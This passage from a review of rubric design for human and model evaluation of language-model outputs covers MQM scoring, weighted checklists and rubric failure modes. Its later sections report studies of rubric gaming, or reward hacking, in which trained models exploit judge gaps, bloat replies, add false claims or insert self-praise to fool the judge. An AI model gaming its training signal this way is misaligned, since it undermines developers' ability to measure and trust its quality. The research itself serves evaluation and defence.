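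Feedback has stronger support as an explanation. In the study by Milička and colleagues, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial for people who received feedback. Those who received none did not improve, and they were right less than half the time when they were most certain. Russell and colleagues gave their heavy users no feedback, but anyone who edits a chatbot's drafts knows where the text came from. Months of such work may provide far more labelled examples than three practice texts or 17 pairs. That would make both the amount of practice and the feedback important, though no experiment has varied them separately.

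Among the Czech participants, however, people who used AI more often were no better at recognising its writing. But the survey asked about work with AI in general, and someone who uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheets may never study its prose. The heavy users in Russell and colleagues' study also did editing, copywriting or creative writing, so their skill with language may have contributed to their success. That study therefore varied familiarity with model writing and, to some extent, subject knowledge. The short trainings by Clark and Milička varied this familiarity together with practice at the task.

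Familiarity can also become outdated. One of the heavy users caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% when OpenAI's newer o1-pro wrote them, and none when the researchers also disguised the text. Russell and colleagues found that this person relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The failure didn't show in the majority vote because the other four still did well. All of these models are now old, so the accuracy figures may not hold for current ones.

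### Subject experts and general readers

Literary writing allows a more direct test of subject knowledge. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and three AI models to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Judges from graduate creative-writing programmes (28 people) and college-educated general readers (516 people) compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written them.

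When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, trained readers favoured the human writers on quality (the odds ratio for choosing the AI excerpt was 0.13), while general readers favoured the AI (1.82). The trained readers also agreed with one another more, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 among the general readers.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works. After that, both groups preferred the AI excerpts for quality. The estimated chance of choosing the AI was 58% for trained readers and 70% for general readers. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which used majority votes, the gap between expert and lay readers on writing quality similarly shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7 after fine-tuning.

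Experts may have a large advantage only while a model makes the mistakes that their training has taught them to notice. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that experts disliked the prompted excerpts more when software could easily identify them as AI, and that features such as clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. The experts may have been recognising machine prose as well as judging literary quality, in which case they differed from general readers in their familiarity with models as well as their subject knowledge. They had also written the human excerpts, although nobody judged their own, so they may have favoured the kind of writing that their programmes teach. There is no answer key for literary quality, and a publisher who wants to please general readers could reasonably follow their verdict instead.

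Experts were also more consistent than lay people in judging emotional support. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three communication experts with crowdworkers on 200 conversations between people. The experts' median weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.58. But expertise helped little where a criterion was vague. The experts' median was 0.77 on how much practical advice a reply gave and only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experience. The study compared raters with different levels of subject knowledge, but it measured their agreement rather than their accuracy.

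### Training people to critique models

To isolate the effect of training, an experiment would take annotators with the same subject knowledge, train a randomly chosen half, and test everyone on replies with known faults. Few such experiments exist for language models.

In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) came close to testing whether training improves critique. They studied whether chatbots that offer mental-health support help users to think for themselves or make them dependent. Seven graduate students in clinical fields scored replies from five models on 20 attributes, such as how far a reply tried to fix the user's problem. The students then attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements and scored replies a second time. Three experts, who had also designed the scoring scheme, supplied the reference scores.

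The retained reviewers matched the experts on 78.8% of the scores, with an average kappa of 0.65 to 0.67. On six attributes, the researchers counted some neighbouring scores as matches, which makes the percentage higher than it would be under strict agreement. The study varied annotation practice but not subject knowledge. But every reviewer attended the workshop, so the study cannot separate the workshop's effect from that of doing the task twice. Repetition is a serious alternative explanation because the students in the film test improved through repetition alone.

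Some projects also teach annotators how models fail. The evaluators for *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark that compares AI and professional work on remote-work projects, learned about common problems in AI-generated work. They also learned not to penalise the AI for a minor flaw if the professional's version had a similar one. This training should help evaluators find familiar faults faster and weigh them more fairly. It could also lead them to overlook a fault that is not on the list, much as one of Russell's heavy users missed the articles by o1-pro. *Remote Labor Index* did not compare these evaluators with untrained ones, so either effect is possible.

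## How rubrics are built and scored

A rubric sets what annotators judge and how their separate judgments combine into a score. Most rubrics follow one of four designs: a single overall scale, separate scales for several qualities, a list of error types with severity levels, or a checklist written for one task.

### Overall and separate scales

With a single overall scale, the annotator reads the output and picks one number. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) at Google used a scale from 0 to 6 in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a study of machine translation. A 6 means the translation matches the source in meaning and has correct grammar. A 4 means it keeps most of the meaning and may have some grammar mistakes. A 2 means it misses significant parts, and a 0 means it loses nearly all the information. The odd numbers have no description.

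Descriptions like these are enough for easy cases, but annotators still have to weigh one fault against another. For example, a translation with perfect grammar and one wrong number partly fits the descriptions of both a 6 and a 4.

Separate scales let annotators rate each quality on its own. POLLUX uses three-point scales with written rules for each level. Martynov and colleagues chose three levels because their meaning is intuitive, and relied on the number of criteria to capture finer distinctions. The critical criteria are instead yes-or-no questions about major violations.

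*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that talk to patients, uses six scales from 1 to 5. The levels are cumulative, so a conversation can earn a 4 only if it also meets every requirement for a 3. Each scale also has failure conditions that force a score of 1, so good work elsewhere can't make up for a critical error. Under such a rule, the chatbot that allowed ten paracetamol tablets a day could get a 1 for safety even if it wrote clearly.

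### MQM, a catalogue of translation errors

Some annotators work from a catalogue of error types. They mark the errors they find, and a formula calculates the score. The best-known catalogue is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a general framework that came out of two European Union research projects and that users adapt to their needs. Freitag and colleagues produced the version that is now standard for machine translation, including at WMT, the field's annual conference and competition.

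The annotators in the study were professional translators. They read the source beside the translation, one segment (a sentence or a few) at a time, with the rest of the document in view. For each error, they highlighted the words and chose a category and a severity.

| Category | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Added content, omitted content, mistranslation, text left untranslated |
| Fluency | Punctuation, spelling, grammar, register (such as a pronoun that is too informal), inconsistency, garbled characters |
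| Terminology | A term that is non-standard or wrong for the context, inconsistent use of terms |
| Style | Awkward wording |
| Locale convention | Wrong format for an address, currency, date, name, telephone number or time |
| Other | Any other problem |
| Source error | A mistake in the original text, which does not affect the score |
| Non-translation | A segment too garbled for the annotator to pick out separate errors |

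When a translation omits something, annotators can highlight the missing words in the source text. This solves the main weakness of error spans, which is that they can't mark text that is absent from the output, but it only works when there is a source. A pharmacist reviewing a chatbot's answer has no original text in which to mark a missing warning.

Severity is a separate choice from category. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, either because it changes the meaning significantly or because it appears in a prominent place. Readers would notice a minor error but would not lose the meaning. Annotators use "neutral" for personal preferences. Each error then costs a fixed number of points:

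| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

Suppose a system translating a medicine leaflet turns "eight tablets" into "ten tablets" in one segment. This is a major error, which adds 5 points. The segment also has a misspelled word and an awkward phrase, minor errors that add 1 point each, and a space before a comma, a minor punctuation error that adds 0.1. The segment scores 7.1, and higher scores are worse. Freitag and colleagues had three translators annotate each segment and averaged their scores, then averaged across segments to score the whole system.

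Annotators mark at most five errors in a segment, choosing the most severe if there are more. Scores therefore run from 0 to 25, and an unusable segment scores the same as five major errors. A minor punctuation error adds so little to the score because it rarely affects meaning and software can easily correct it, so it mainly helps separate systems that are otherwise equal. Leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" changes the meaning, so it is a major error and adds the full 5 points.

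To choose the weight for major errors, Freitag and colleagues fixed minor errors at 1 point and tried values from 1 to 10 for major ones. The MQM standard recommends 10. For each value, they resampled the data and checked whether the translation systems stayed in the same order. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems. That makes 5 a good setting for ranking translation systems, but it does not show that a major error harms a reader five times as much as a minor one. A team that adapted the scheme to medical advice would have to choose its own weights.

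Because of the five-error limit, minor errors in a segment can add up to at most 5 points, the same penalty as one major error. Minor errors can still outweigh a major one across a document. For example, six segments with one minor error each are penalised more in total than a single segment with the wrong number of tablets.

Many versions of MQM also have a "critical" severity for the worst errors. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because its meaning depends on what the translation is for, and they expected annotators to disagree about where it begins. *REBEAL* (2026), which collects WMT annotations from 2022 to 2024, still uses their weights and scores any error marked critical as major. The wrong number of tablets in a medicine leaflet therefore counts as much as a serious mistranslation in a restaurant review. That is reasonable for comparing general-purpose systems, but it would be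 a poor way to decide whether the leaflet is safe to print.

Another difficulty with adding up penalties is that the total grows with the length of the text, as Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Error Span Annotation*. If a segment with two major errors appears twice in a row, the penalty doubles from 10 to 20, although the translation is no worse. Totals are therefore comparable only between translations of the same text.

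### Scoring a checklist

A checklist sets out what a good reply to one prompt must contain and which mistakes it must avoid. An annotator or a model judge marks each criterion yes or no. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built *PRBench* this way. It has 1,100 questions about finance and law, each with 10 to 30 criteria written by professionals in those fields.

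Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10. The writer first chooses one of six bands, from "critically important" (+8 to +10) to "critically detrimental" (−8 to −10), and then a number within the band. The formula for the score follows HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria answered "yes", including penalties) / (sum of the positive weights)

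A hypothetical checklist for the paracetamol question could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that an adult can take at most eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours | +10 | Yes | +10 |
| Says to leave at least four hours between doses | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Tells the user to check whether the cold remedy contains paracetamol | +5 | No | 0 |
| Says that someone who has taken too many tablets can wait for symptoms before getting help | −8 | Yes | −8 |

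The reply earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of a possible 20, or 35%. Without the dangerous advice in the last row, it would have scored 75%. A reply that met none of the positive criteria and triggered the penalty would score −40%. PRBench keeps such negative scores when it averages a model's results, then sets the average to zero if it is negative.

In a weighted sum, points for meeting good criteria can offset penalties for serious errors. A reply that met all three positive criteria but also gave the dangerous advice would score 60%, while one that gave only the correct limit would score 50%. A pharmacist would probably prefer the second reply, because paracetamol can damage the liver before an overdose causes obvious symptoms. A failure condition like those in *PatientAgentBench* would rank the dangerous reply last.

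The wording of a criterion also affects the result. Suppose the writer replaces the last row with "Does not say that someone who has taken too many tablets can wait for symptoms", worth +8. The same reply now earns 15 points out of 28, or 54%, although it has not changed. For comparisons between categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues use an adjusted score that removes this effect by subtracting the lowest possible total, here −8, from both parts of the fraction:

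(7 − (−8)) / (20 − (−8)) = 15/28 = 54%

Some projects leave out penalties. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a benchmark of research questions whose criteria carry weights from 1, for a point that is nice to have, to 3, for a core finding. The score is the weighted share of criteria that a reply meets. Applied to the three positive criteria above, that formula would give the reply 75%, with no deduction for the dangerous advice.

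### Writing the criteria

The writer of a checklist usually works out the answer first. Samaya, a company that makes AI tools for financial analysts, has experts follow four steps, which Baziotis sets out in *Criteria-Eval*:

1. Fix a date for the question, so that the checklist doesn't demand facts published later.
2. Set the scope, such as the period and the companies to cover.
3. Research the answer in authoritative sources, without AI tools.
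4. Write each required point as a separate sentence and note its source.

Other teams start with a rubric drafted by a language model. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of professional tasks from ByteDance, a model proposed criteria based on the prompt and an expert's reference answer. Experts then developed them, and at least one more expert reviewed every line. This saves labour, but Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *ResearchRubrics* that people who only review a model's criteria may stay too close to them. An expert could easily approve a plausible list that omits an important criterion. Sharma and colleagues had one person write each checklist, a second revise it with the first, and a third review it independently.

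Review by a second person is better at catching bad criteria than missing ones. At the end of the work on PRBench, independent experts judged 93.9% of the criteria valid. They assessed criteria already on the lists, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the lists were complete.

Rubric writers also have to remove overlaps, because a reply loses marks twice for one fault if two criteria cover the same thing. The experts behind POLLUX first proposed 22 criteria that could apply to any text. Five researchers compared all 231 pairs and merged those that at least three of them considered related, which left 13 criteria. In the finished annotations, the strongest correlation between any two criteria was 0.13, so the remaining criteria seem to measure different things.

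Testing a checklist on real outputs reveals further gaps. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates and revises checklists automatically, is instructed to list the faults in a weak reply and check whether the current criteria would penalise each one. It adds a criterion for any concrete, relevant fault they would not penalise. It skips vague or purely stylistic complaints and splits complaints that combine several requirements.

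Strong replies are also useful for testing checklists. In an example from *Chasing the Tail* (2025), two good replies about a patient with serious symptoms received the same score until the checklist gained a criterion about urgent imaging, which only one reply met. The study's original checklists picked the better of two relatively good replies 40.3% of the time, according to a judge that the researchers treated as correct. Revising the checklists against four pairs of strong replies raised this to 49.2%. Ties counted as errors, so the first figure does not mean that the checklists were worse than guessing.

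Unusual scores can point to a faulty checklist. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday research tasks, describes checking low-scoring tasks for flaws and tightening those that were too easy. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says a task is probably broken if a strong model fails it in every one of many attempts. It recommends keeping a reference solution that passes every check, to prove that the task is possible.

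These adjustments also affect what a percentage score means. The checklist-writing instructions in *Chasing the Tail* suggest that a model should fail about half the criteria. A score of 35% therefore depends partly on how demanding the writer chose to be and isn't comparable with a score from another benchmark.

### Making a vague criterion precise

Anthropic considers a task well written if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Microsoft (2026) similarly advises writing each criterion so that a judge applying it to the same output reaches the same verdict each time.

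Suppose the first draft of a criterion is "The reply is accurate and gives suitable warnings." Two pharmacists apply it to a reply that correctly gives the limit as eight tablets and ends with "Ask a pharmacist if you are unsure." One of them passes the reply. The other fails it because it does not mention the cold remedy. The team can repair the criterion in four steps:

1. Separate the two requirements. Accuracy and warnings become different criteria, so that a reply can pass one and fail the other.
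2. Put the answer in the criterion. "Gives the correct limit" is useful only to an annotator who knows the limit. *Chasing the Tail* makes the same repair when it changes a criterion about naming the capital of Canada so that it includes "Ottawa".
3. Replace "suitable warnings" with the specific warning that this user needs.
4. Settle the borderline case that divided the pharmacists.

The second half of the original criterion then becomes: "Tells the user to check whether the cold remedy contains paracetamol. General advice to ask a pharmacist does not count." Both pharmacists would now fail the reply, but they would agree equally well if the team had decided to count general advice.

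A precise criterion can also be too narrow. If it specifies eight tablets, a judge who applies it literally might fail a reply that correctly gives the limit as 4 grams. To prevent this, the criterion's writer can list acceptable alternatives. For a question about how a bank should handle a cash shortage, one PRBench criterion requires at least two of six named ways to time payments.

### Cost, detail and judgment

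| Design | Cost | What a developer learns | What the annotator has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single overall scale | Low for each output | How good the output is overall | Which faults count, and how much |
| Separate scales | Rises with the number of scales | Which qualities are weak | The level on each scale |
| Error catalogue | High for each output | The place, type and severity of each fault | What is an error, and how severe it is |
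| Task checklist | High to write, lower to apply | Which requirements the output missed | Whether the output meets each criterion |

Kocmi and colleagues estimate that annotating a segment with MQM can cost up to about ten times as much as giving it a single score. To reduce the cost, they designed Error Span Annotation, in which annotators mark errors as major or minor, without classifying them by type, and then give the segment a score from 0 to 100. With this method, the typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM. MQM specialists also earned twice as much per hour, so MQM cost nearly three times as much per segment.

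The cheaper method ranked translation systems equally well. It put 74 of 78 pairs of systems in the same order as WMT's own MQM annotations did, the same number as when Kocmi and colleagues repeated the MQM annotation themselves. Error categories may therefore be unnecessary for a team that only wants to know which system is best. They are still useful for improving a system, because they show whether most of its errors concern grammar, terminology or omissions. Kocmi and colleagues accept the loss of this information and point out that someone can classify the marked errors later.

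With checklists, experts do most of their work before anyone grades a reply. Sharma and colleagues report more than 2,800 hours for 101 tasks, or about 28 hours each. Samaya's experts spent more than 8,000 hours on 3,000 questions, or under three hours each. The first figure includes several rounds of review, which may explain part of the difference. A developer can reuse a checklist for every new model, but each new prompt needs its own checklist. MQM, by contrast, works for any translation.

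Some projects combine rating scales with yes-or-no checks to get the advantages of both. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), experts score reports from 0 to 3 on five general criteria, and yes-or-no checks cover the details of each task.

All of the designs depend on judgment. MQM fixes the penalty for an error, but annotators still decide what counts as one. On the same segments, WMT's annotators marked an average of 3.37 errors per segment, while those hired by Kocmi and colleagues marked 0.53. Kocmi and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the two groups of annotators. Even one person's marks are incomplete. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators who reviewed their own annotations deleted about 10% of the errors they had marked and added 30% to 41% more.

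A checklist moves much of the judgment from the annotator to the checklist's writer, so an answer's score can depend on who wrote the checklist. To measure how much two experts' checklists overlap, Baziotis composed answers that met every criterion on one expert's checklist and graded them against another expert's checklist for the same question. On average, these answers met only about 29% of the second expert's criteria. Baziotis attributes this to the open-ended questions, which have several good answers, and to the instruction to write exhaustive lists.

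## What rubrics leave out

The checklists written by Baziotis's experts overlap little, so any one checklist omits much of what another expert would ask for. Many of these omissions are harmless, but some let a serious fault through even if the judge marks every criterion correctly. Model judges also make mistakes when they apply sound criteria, which is a separate problem.

### How a bad reply gets a good score

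A rubric fails most simply when none of its criteria covers a fault. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a user who asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" but gave no interest rate. One reply assumed 3% and calculated a total, while another asked for the rate. A rubric written by a language model checked only the arithmetic, so the reply with the invented rate passed and the reply that asked for the rate failed because it gave no number. The human-written rubric checked whether the reply identified that information was missing.

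A criterion can also reward a surface sign of quality. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a checklist from a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. The checklist covers nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". A reply that says "Young children get this injury because of ligament laxity" earns the point for the phrase, although a parent who doesn't know the term learns nothing from it. "Young children's ligaments are loose, so the bone slips out easily" is more useful but doesn't earn the point.

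A rubric can list every relevant criterion and still weight them wrongly. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a project for external review. The rubric awards 5 points each for using the correct filename, reporting a certain figure and including clear headings, but only 1 for making the right recommendation. A memo that recommends the wrong decision could still score 15 out of 16, or 94%. A later version of the study found a milder form of this problem in 10 of 48 human-written rubrics, where the weights tended to be higher for criteria that a five-member panel considered less necessary.

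Some faults show only across many replies. Late in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the model they were training answered one question after another with the same repeated headings and placeholder lists. A single reply can look well organised, but a person who read fifty would see that the model had stopped fitting its answers to the questions. Long conversations can hide faults too. Suppose a lonely user writes to a chatbot every evening for a month, and it always replies, "That sounds painful. I'm here whenever you want to talk." Each reply would pass a criterion for warmth, but annotators applying a rubric to single replies can't penalise the chatbot for never encouraging the user to call a friend.

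Scoring a reply item by item can also miss faults in the reply as a whole. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One reply adds that the calcium carbonate responsible is "slightly soluble in acidic conditions", which is true but unnecessary, and it still gets full marks. One such aside does little harm, but if every sentence had one, the reader would struggle to find the test itself, and the reply would still meet the criterion. Zhang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no checklists may similarly fail to capture finer gradations of quality in creative writing.

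### Eight failure modes

Qi and colleagues, most of them at the data company Snorkel AI, derived their taxonomy from 85 real rubrics. These came from five sources, two with human-written rubrics and three with automatically generated ones, and covered tasks including coding, creative writing and research reports. In the first round, three experts wrote free-text critiques of the rubrics, and GPT-5.2 proposed categories from these critiques. The experts revised the categories, applied them to more rubrics and noted any fault that didn't fit. After four rounds they agreed that no new categories were appearing.

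| Group | Failure mode | What is wrong | Kappa | Human-written rubrics affected | Generated rubrics affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective | Terms such as "clear" have no objective anchor | 0.59 | 53% | 87% |
| Reliability | Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | 0.54 | 26% | 60% |
| Reliability | Ungrounded | The judge must check a fact but has no answer or source | 0.73 | 42% | 47% |
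| Content validity | Misaligned or rigid | The rubric grades the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | 0.57 | 63% | 20% |
| Content validity | Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the prompt requires | 0.69 | 47% | 37% |
| Consequential validity | Hackable | A reply can reach a top score without being better | 0.74 | 0% | 13% |
| Consequential validity | Low signal | Good and bad replies get similar scores | 0.86 | 21% | 40% |
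| Consequential validity | Redundant | Two criteria score the same thing | 0.70 | 26% | 23% |

In a final check, pairs of experts agreed on 87% of the labels, with an average kappa of 0.64. The check was probably small, because agreement on each mode was 80%, 87% or 93%, the rates three raters would produce if they split on three, two or one of ten rubrics. The differences in kappa between the modes may therefore come from one or two rubrics.

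The last two columns of the table also come from small samples, since their percentages are consistent with 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics, but the large gaps are still informative. People tended to write rubrics that were too strict or graded the wrong thing, while automatic methods tended to produce vague and bundled criteria, and neither approach reliably produced a complete list.

The taxonomy covers most of the failures described above, and the later version adds miscalibrated weights as a ninth failure mode. But it applies to one rubric and one prompt at a time, so it has no category for faults that appear only across many replies. It also has no category for a reply that meets every sensible criterion but is still poor as a whole.

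Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, applied the taxonomy to HealthBench Professional, which has physician-written rubrics for 525 medical conversations. By majority vote, five model judges found that the rubrics for 89% of the conversations lacked a criterion for something the prompt implied. This is weak evidence, because the judges agreed poorly on which rubrics and criteria were faulty (the average kappa for each mode was between 0.08 and 0.30) and no clinician checked their labels.

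Dixit and Hosseini's experiment on bundled criteria is stronger. They split each "at least one of" criterion into separate criteria and had the same judge regrade the same replies. For example, if a criterion worth 6 points for at least one of three pieces of advice is split into three criteria worth 2 points each, a reply with one piece of advice drops from 6 points to 2. In the affected conversations, scores fell by 8 to 16 points, depending on the model and the judge. Splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 19 points in the conversations that had them. A percentage score therefore depends partly on how the physician grouped the requirements, but the ranking of the six models did not change. Dixit and Hosseini also point out that the original grouping may be right, since a physician who would accept any one of three treatments has no reason to reward a reply for listing all three.

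### Are the criteria the bottleneck?

RubricBench measures how much a verdict depends on who wrote the criteria. It contains 1,147 pairs of replies for which people had already recorded a preference. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, such as pairs where the worse reply was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one or sounded more confident. Experts then wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the replies.

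Two people chose the better reply in each of 100 randomly sampled pairs, using both the human-written rubrics and rubrics written by Google's Gemini. Gemini did the same. The table shows how often their choices matched the recorded preference. Guessing would match it 50% of the time.

| Judge | With human-written rubrics | With model-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

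People scored 31 percentage points lower with model-written rubrics than with human-written ones, and Gemini scored 29 points lower. Gemini scored only 9 points below people when both used the human-written rubrics, and 7 points below when both used the model-written ones. On these pairs, the choice of rubric mattered far more than the choice of judge, which is why Zhang and colleagues call rubric quality the bottleneck.

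All seven model judges that Zhang and colleagues tested on the full set were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with their own. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75% of the time with two randomly chosen human-written criteria per pair. It was right 58% of the time with its own rubrics, and generating up to 32 of them did not help.

The models often missed unstated requirements. One user asked for Java code that would convert any SQL database query into a MongoDB query "to handle all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human-written rubric required the reply to admit this. The model-written rubric required particular software libraries and was written as if full coverage were possible, so a reply that falsely claimed to handle everything scored higher than one that explained the limits.

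The test with people used only 100 pairs, two annotators and rubrics from one model. Chance could shift the 61% by about ten points either way, which might explain much of the 9-point gap between the annotators and Gemini but could not plausibly explain a drop of 31 points. The annotators also did not judge the pairs without a rubric, so we can't tell whether Gemini's criteria misled them or merely failed to help. Since Zhang and colleagues picked pairs that would fool a superficial judge, the gap is probably smaller for ordinary replies.

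Zhang and colleagues also report that the automatic methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human-written criteria. Baziotis found low overlap between two experts as well, so the drop in accuracy is better evidence that the models' criteria were worse.

### What happens when models train on rubric scores

A gap in the rubric produces some wrong verdicts when a developer only tests a model, but a model trained on the rubric can learn to exploit the gap. In reinforcement learning with rubrics, the model writes several replies to each prompt, a judge model scores them against a checklist, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. After hundreds of rounds, the model may have learned rubric gaming, which means raising its score without a matching improvement in its replies.

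Yang and colleagues tracked this process in an experiment at Scale AI, which Scale Labs, the company's research site, presented on 10 September 2026. They trained small open models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) on medical and science rubrics, using a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, for the training scores. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model on new questions with different rubrics. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so it would have been expensive to use for every training reply.

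Both judges' scores rose at first. For the largest model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen by 21.5 percentage points at step 600. If the stronger judge were merely stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout, but they would not have fallen while the other judge's rose.

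The remedy, rubric dropout, omits a random part of each checklist from the score at every training step. The same shortened list applies to all replies to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time, whereas a reply that is good in many ways still scores well. The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

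| Model size | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% dropped | Medical, 50% dropped | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the largest model still lost 16.4 points from its peak on science questions. The best score during training was about the same with or without dropout, so a developer who could afford the stronger judge might do nearly as well by stopping at the peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because the shortened lists no longer covered everything that mattered.

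The medical gains are also less certain than they look, because almost every figure in the table comes from a single training run. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout, which had produced the largest medical gain, the second run averaged 23.1%, about the same as without dropout. The science results are more convincing because all six dropout runs beat their baselines, some by a wide margin.

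Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole. This raised the stronger judge's score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the 2.8-point gain depends on a comparison with the weaker of two repeated runs.

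Both judges in this experiment graded against rubrics, so neither score would reflect a fault the rubrics did not mention. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, tested for such faults in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model using a strong judge, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria. The panel then compared the model's medical replies from before and after training. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

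The panel's ratings without the rubric suggest why. On a scale from 1 to 7, the replies gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. During training, the replies also grew longer and included more false claims. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on whether its claims were true or whether it avoided something undesirable. A rubric writer who can list the facts that belong in a good answer still can't list every way an answer might be wrong or bloated.

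This is the most direct evidence that a model can game a rubric even when the judge applies it well. The trained model's score on HealthBench, an outside rubric, also kept rising to the end, so it did not reveal the problem. But the verdicts without a rubric also came from language models, and no physician compared the replies. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics with more penalties, so the link between the rubrics' emphasis and the decline in quality is a correlation.

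How soon gaming begins varies widely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in a judge and test whether the model exploits them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty training scores, reports that in one such experiment models began exploiting the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited two of the eight. A training run that looks sound after 100 steps can therefore still go wrong. An automated auditor with no access to the judge flagged all six runs in which gaming occurred, which suggests that a close reading of the replies can reveal gaming that is not visible in the scores.

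### The case for rubrics

These problems are easier to find in a rubric than in an unexplained score. A reader of the model-written checklist for the savings question can see that no criterion covers an invented interest rate. Dixit and Hosseini could split criteria and regrade the same replies only because the physicians had written their criteria down. For the same reason, Mahmoud and colleagues could calculate how much of the weight rewarded completeness.

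Rubrics also make judgments more comparable. Two annotators or two model judges who work from the same list at least answer the same questions. Even weak rubrics were better than none in RubricBench, where all seven model judges became 2 to 19 points more accurate when they wrote criteria before choosing a reply.

Gaming also occurs with reward models that learn from human preferences. As with rubrics, real quality rises and then falls as training continues. *Chasing the Tail* reports that rubric-based training substantially reduced this problem. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but produced better models when used for training. Dropping rubrics would therefore not remove the risk of gaming, and it would make the cause harder to trace.

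### Turning comments into criteria

A comment box is the simplest way to record a fault that the rubric omits. An annotator can write "it made up the interest rate" even if the checklist covers only the arithmetic. Annotators can also use comments to judge the reply as a whole, as in "everything here is right, but I gave up halfway". If several annotators complain about the same headings in replies to different prompts, a supervisor who reads their comments together can spot a fault that no single reply would show.

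Comments are a poor measure of how common a fault is. One annotator may mention the invented rate while another notices it and writes about something else, so a reply can have a fault that no comment mentions. A project can instead use comments to discover faults and criteria to count them. Qi and colleagues built their taxonomy this way, starting from free-text critiques and then labelling every rubric with the resulting categories.

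The best evidence on adding criteria during training comes from Rezaei and colleagues, although they used a language model in place of human commentators. At each training step, the language model compared replies from the current version of the model being trained with replies from an earlier version. It listed differences that the human-written rubric did not cover and turned them into about eight new criteria per prompt. Results were up to 8% better than with the original rubrics alone. The test rubrics contained none of the new criteria, so the improvement did not come simply from training on criteria used in the test.

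Comparing a model's new replies with its old ones makes it possible to respond to behaviour that nobody foresaw. Rezaei and colleagues mention models that learned to praise their own replies with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the judge. A rubric writer would probably not think to forbid this in advance, but it is obvious in a comparison.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that the true quality of a reply is a weighted sum:

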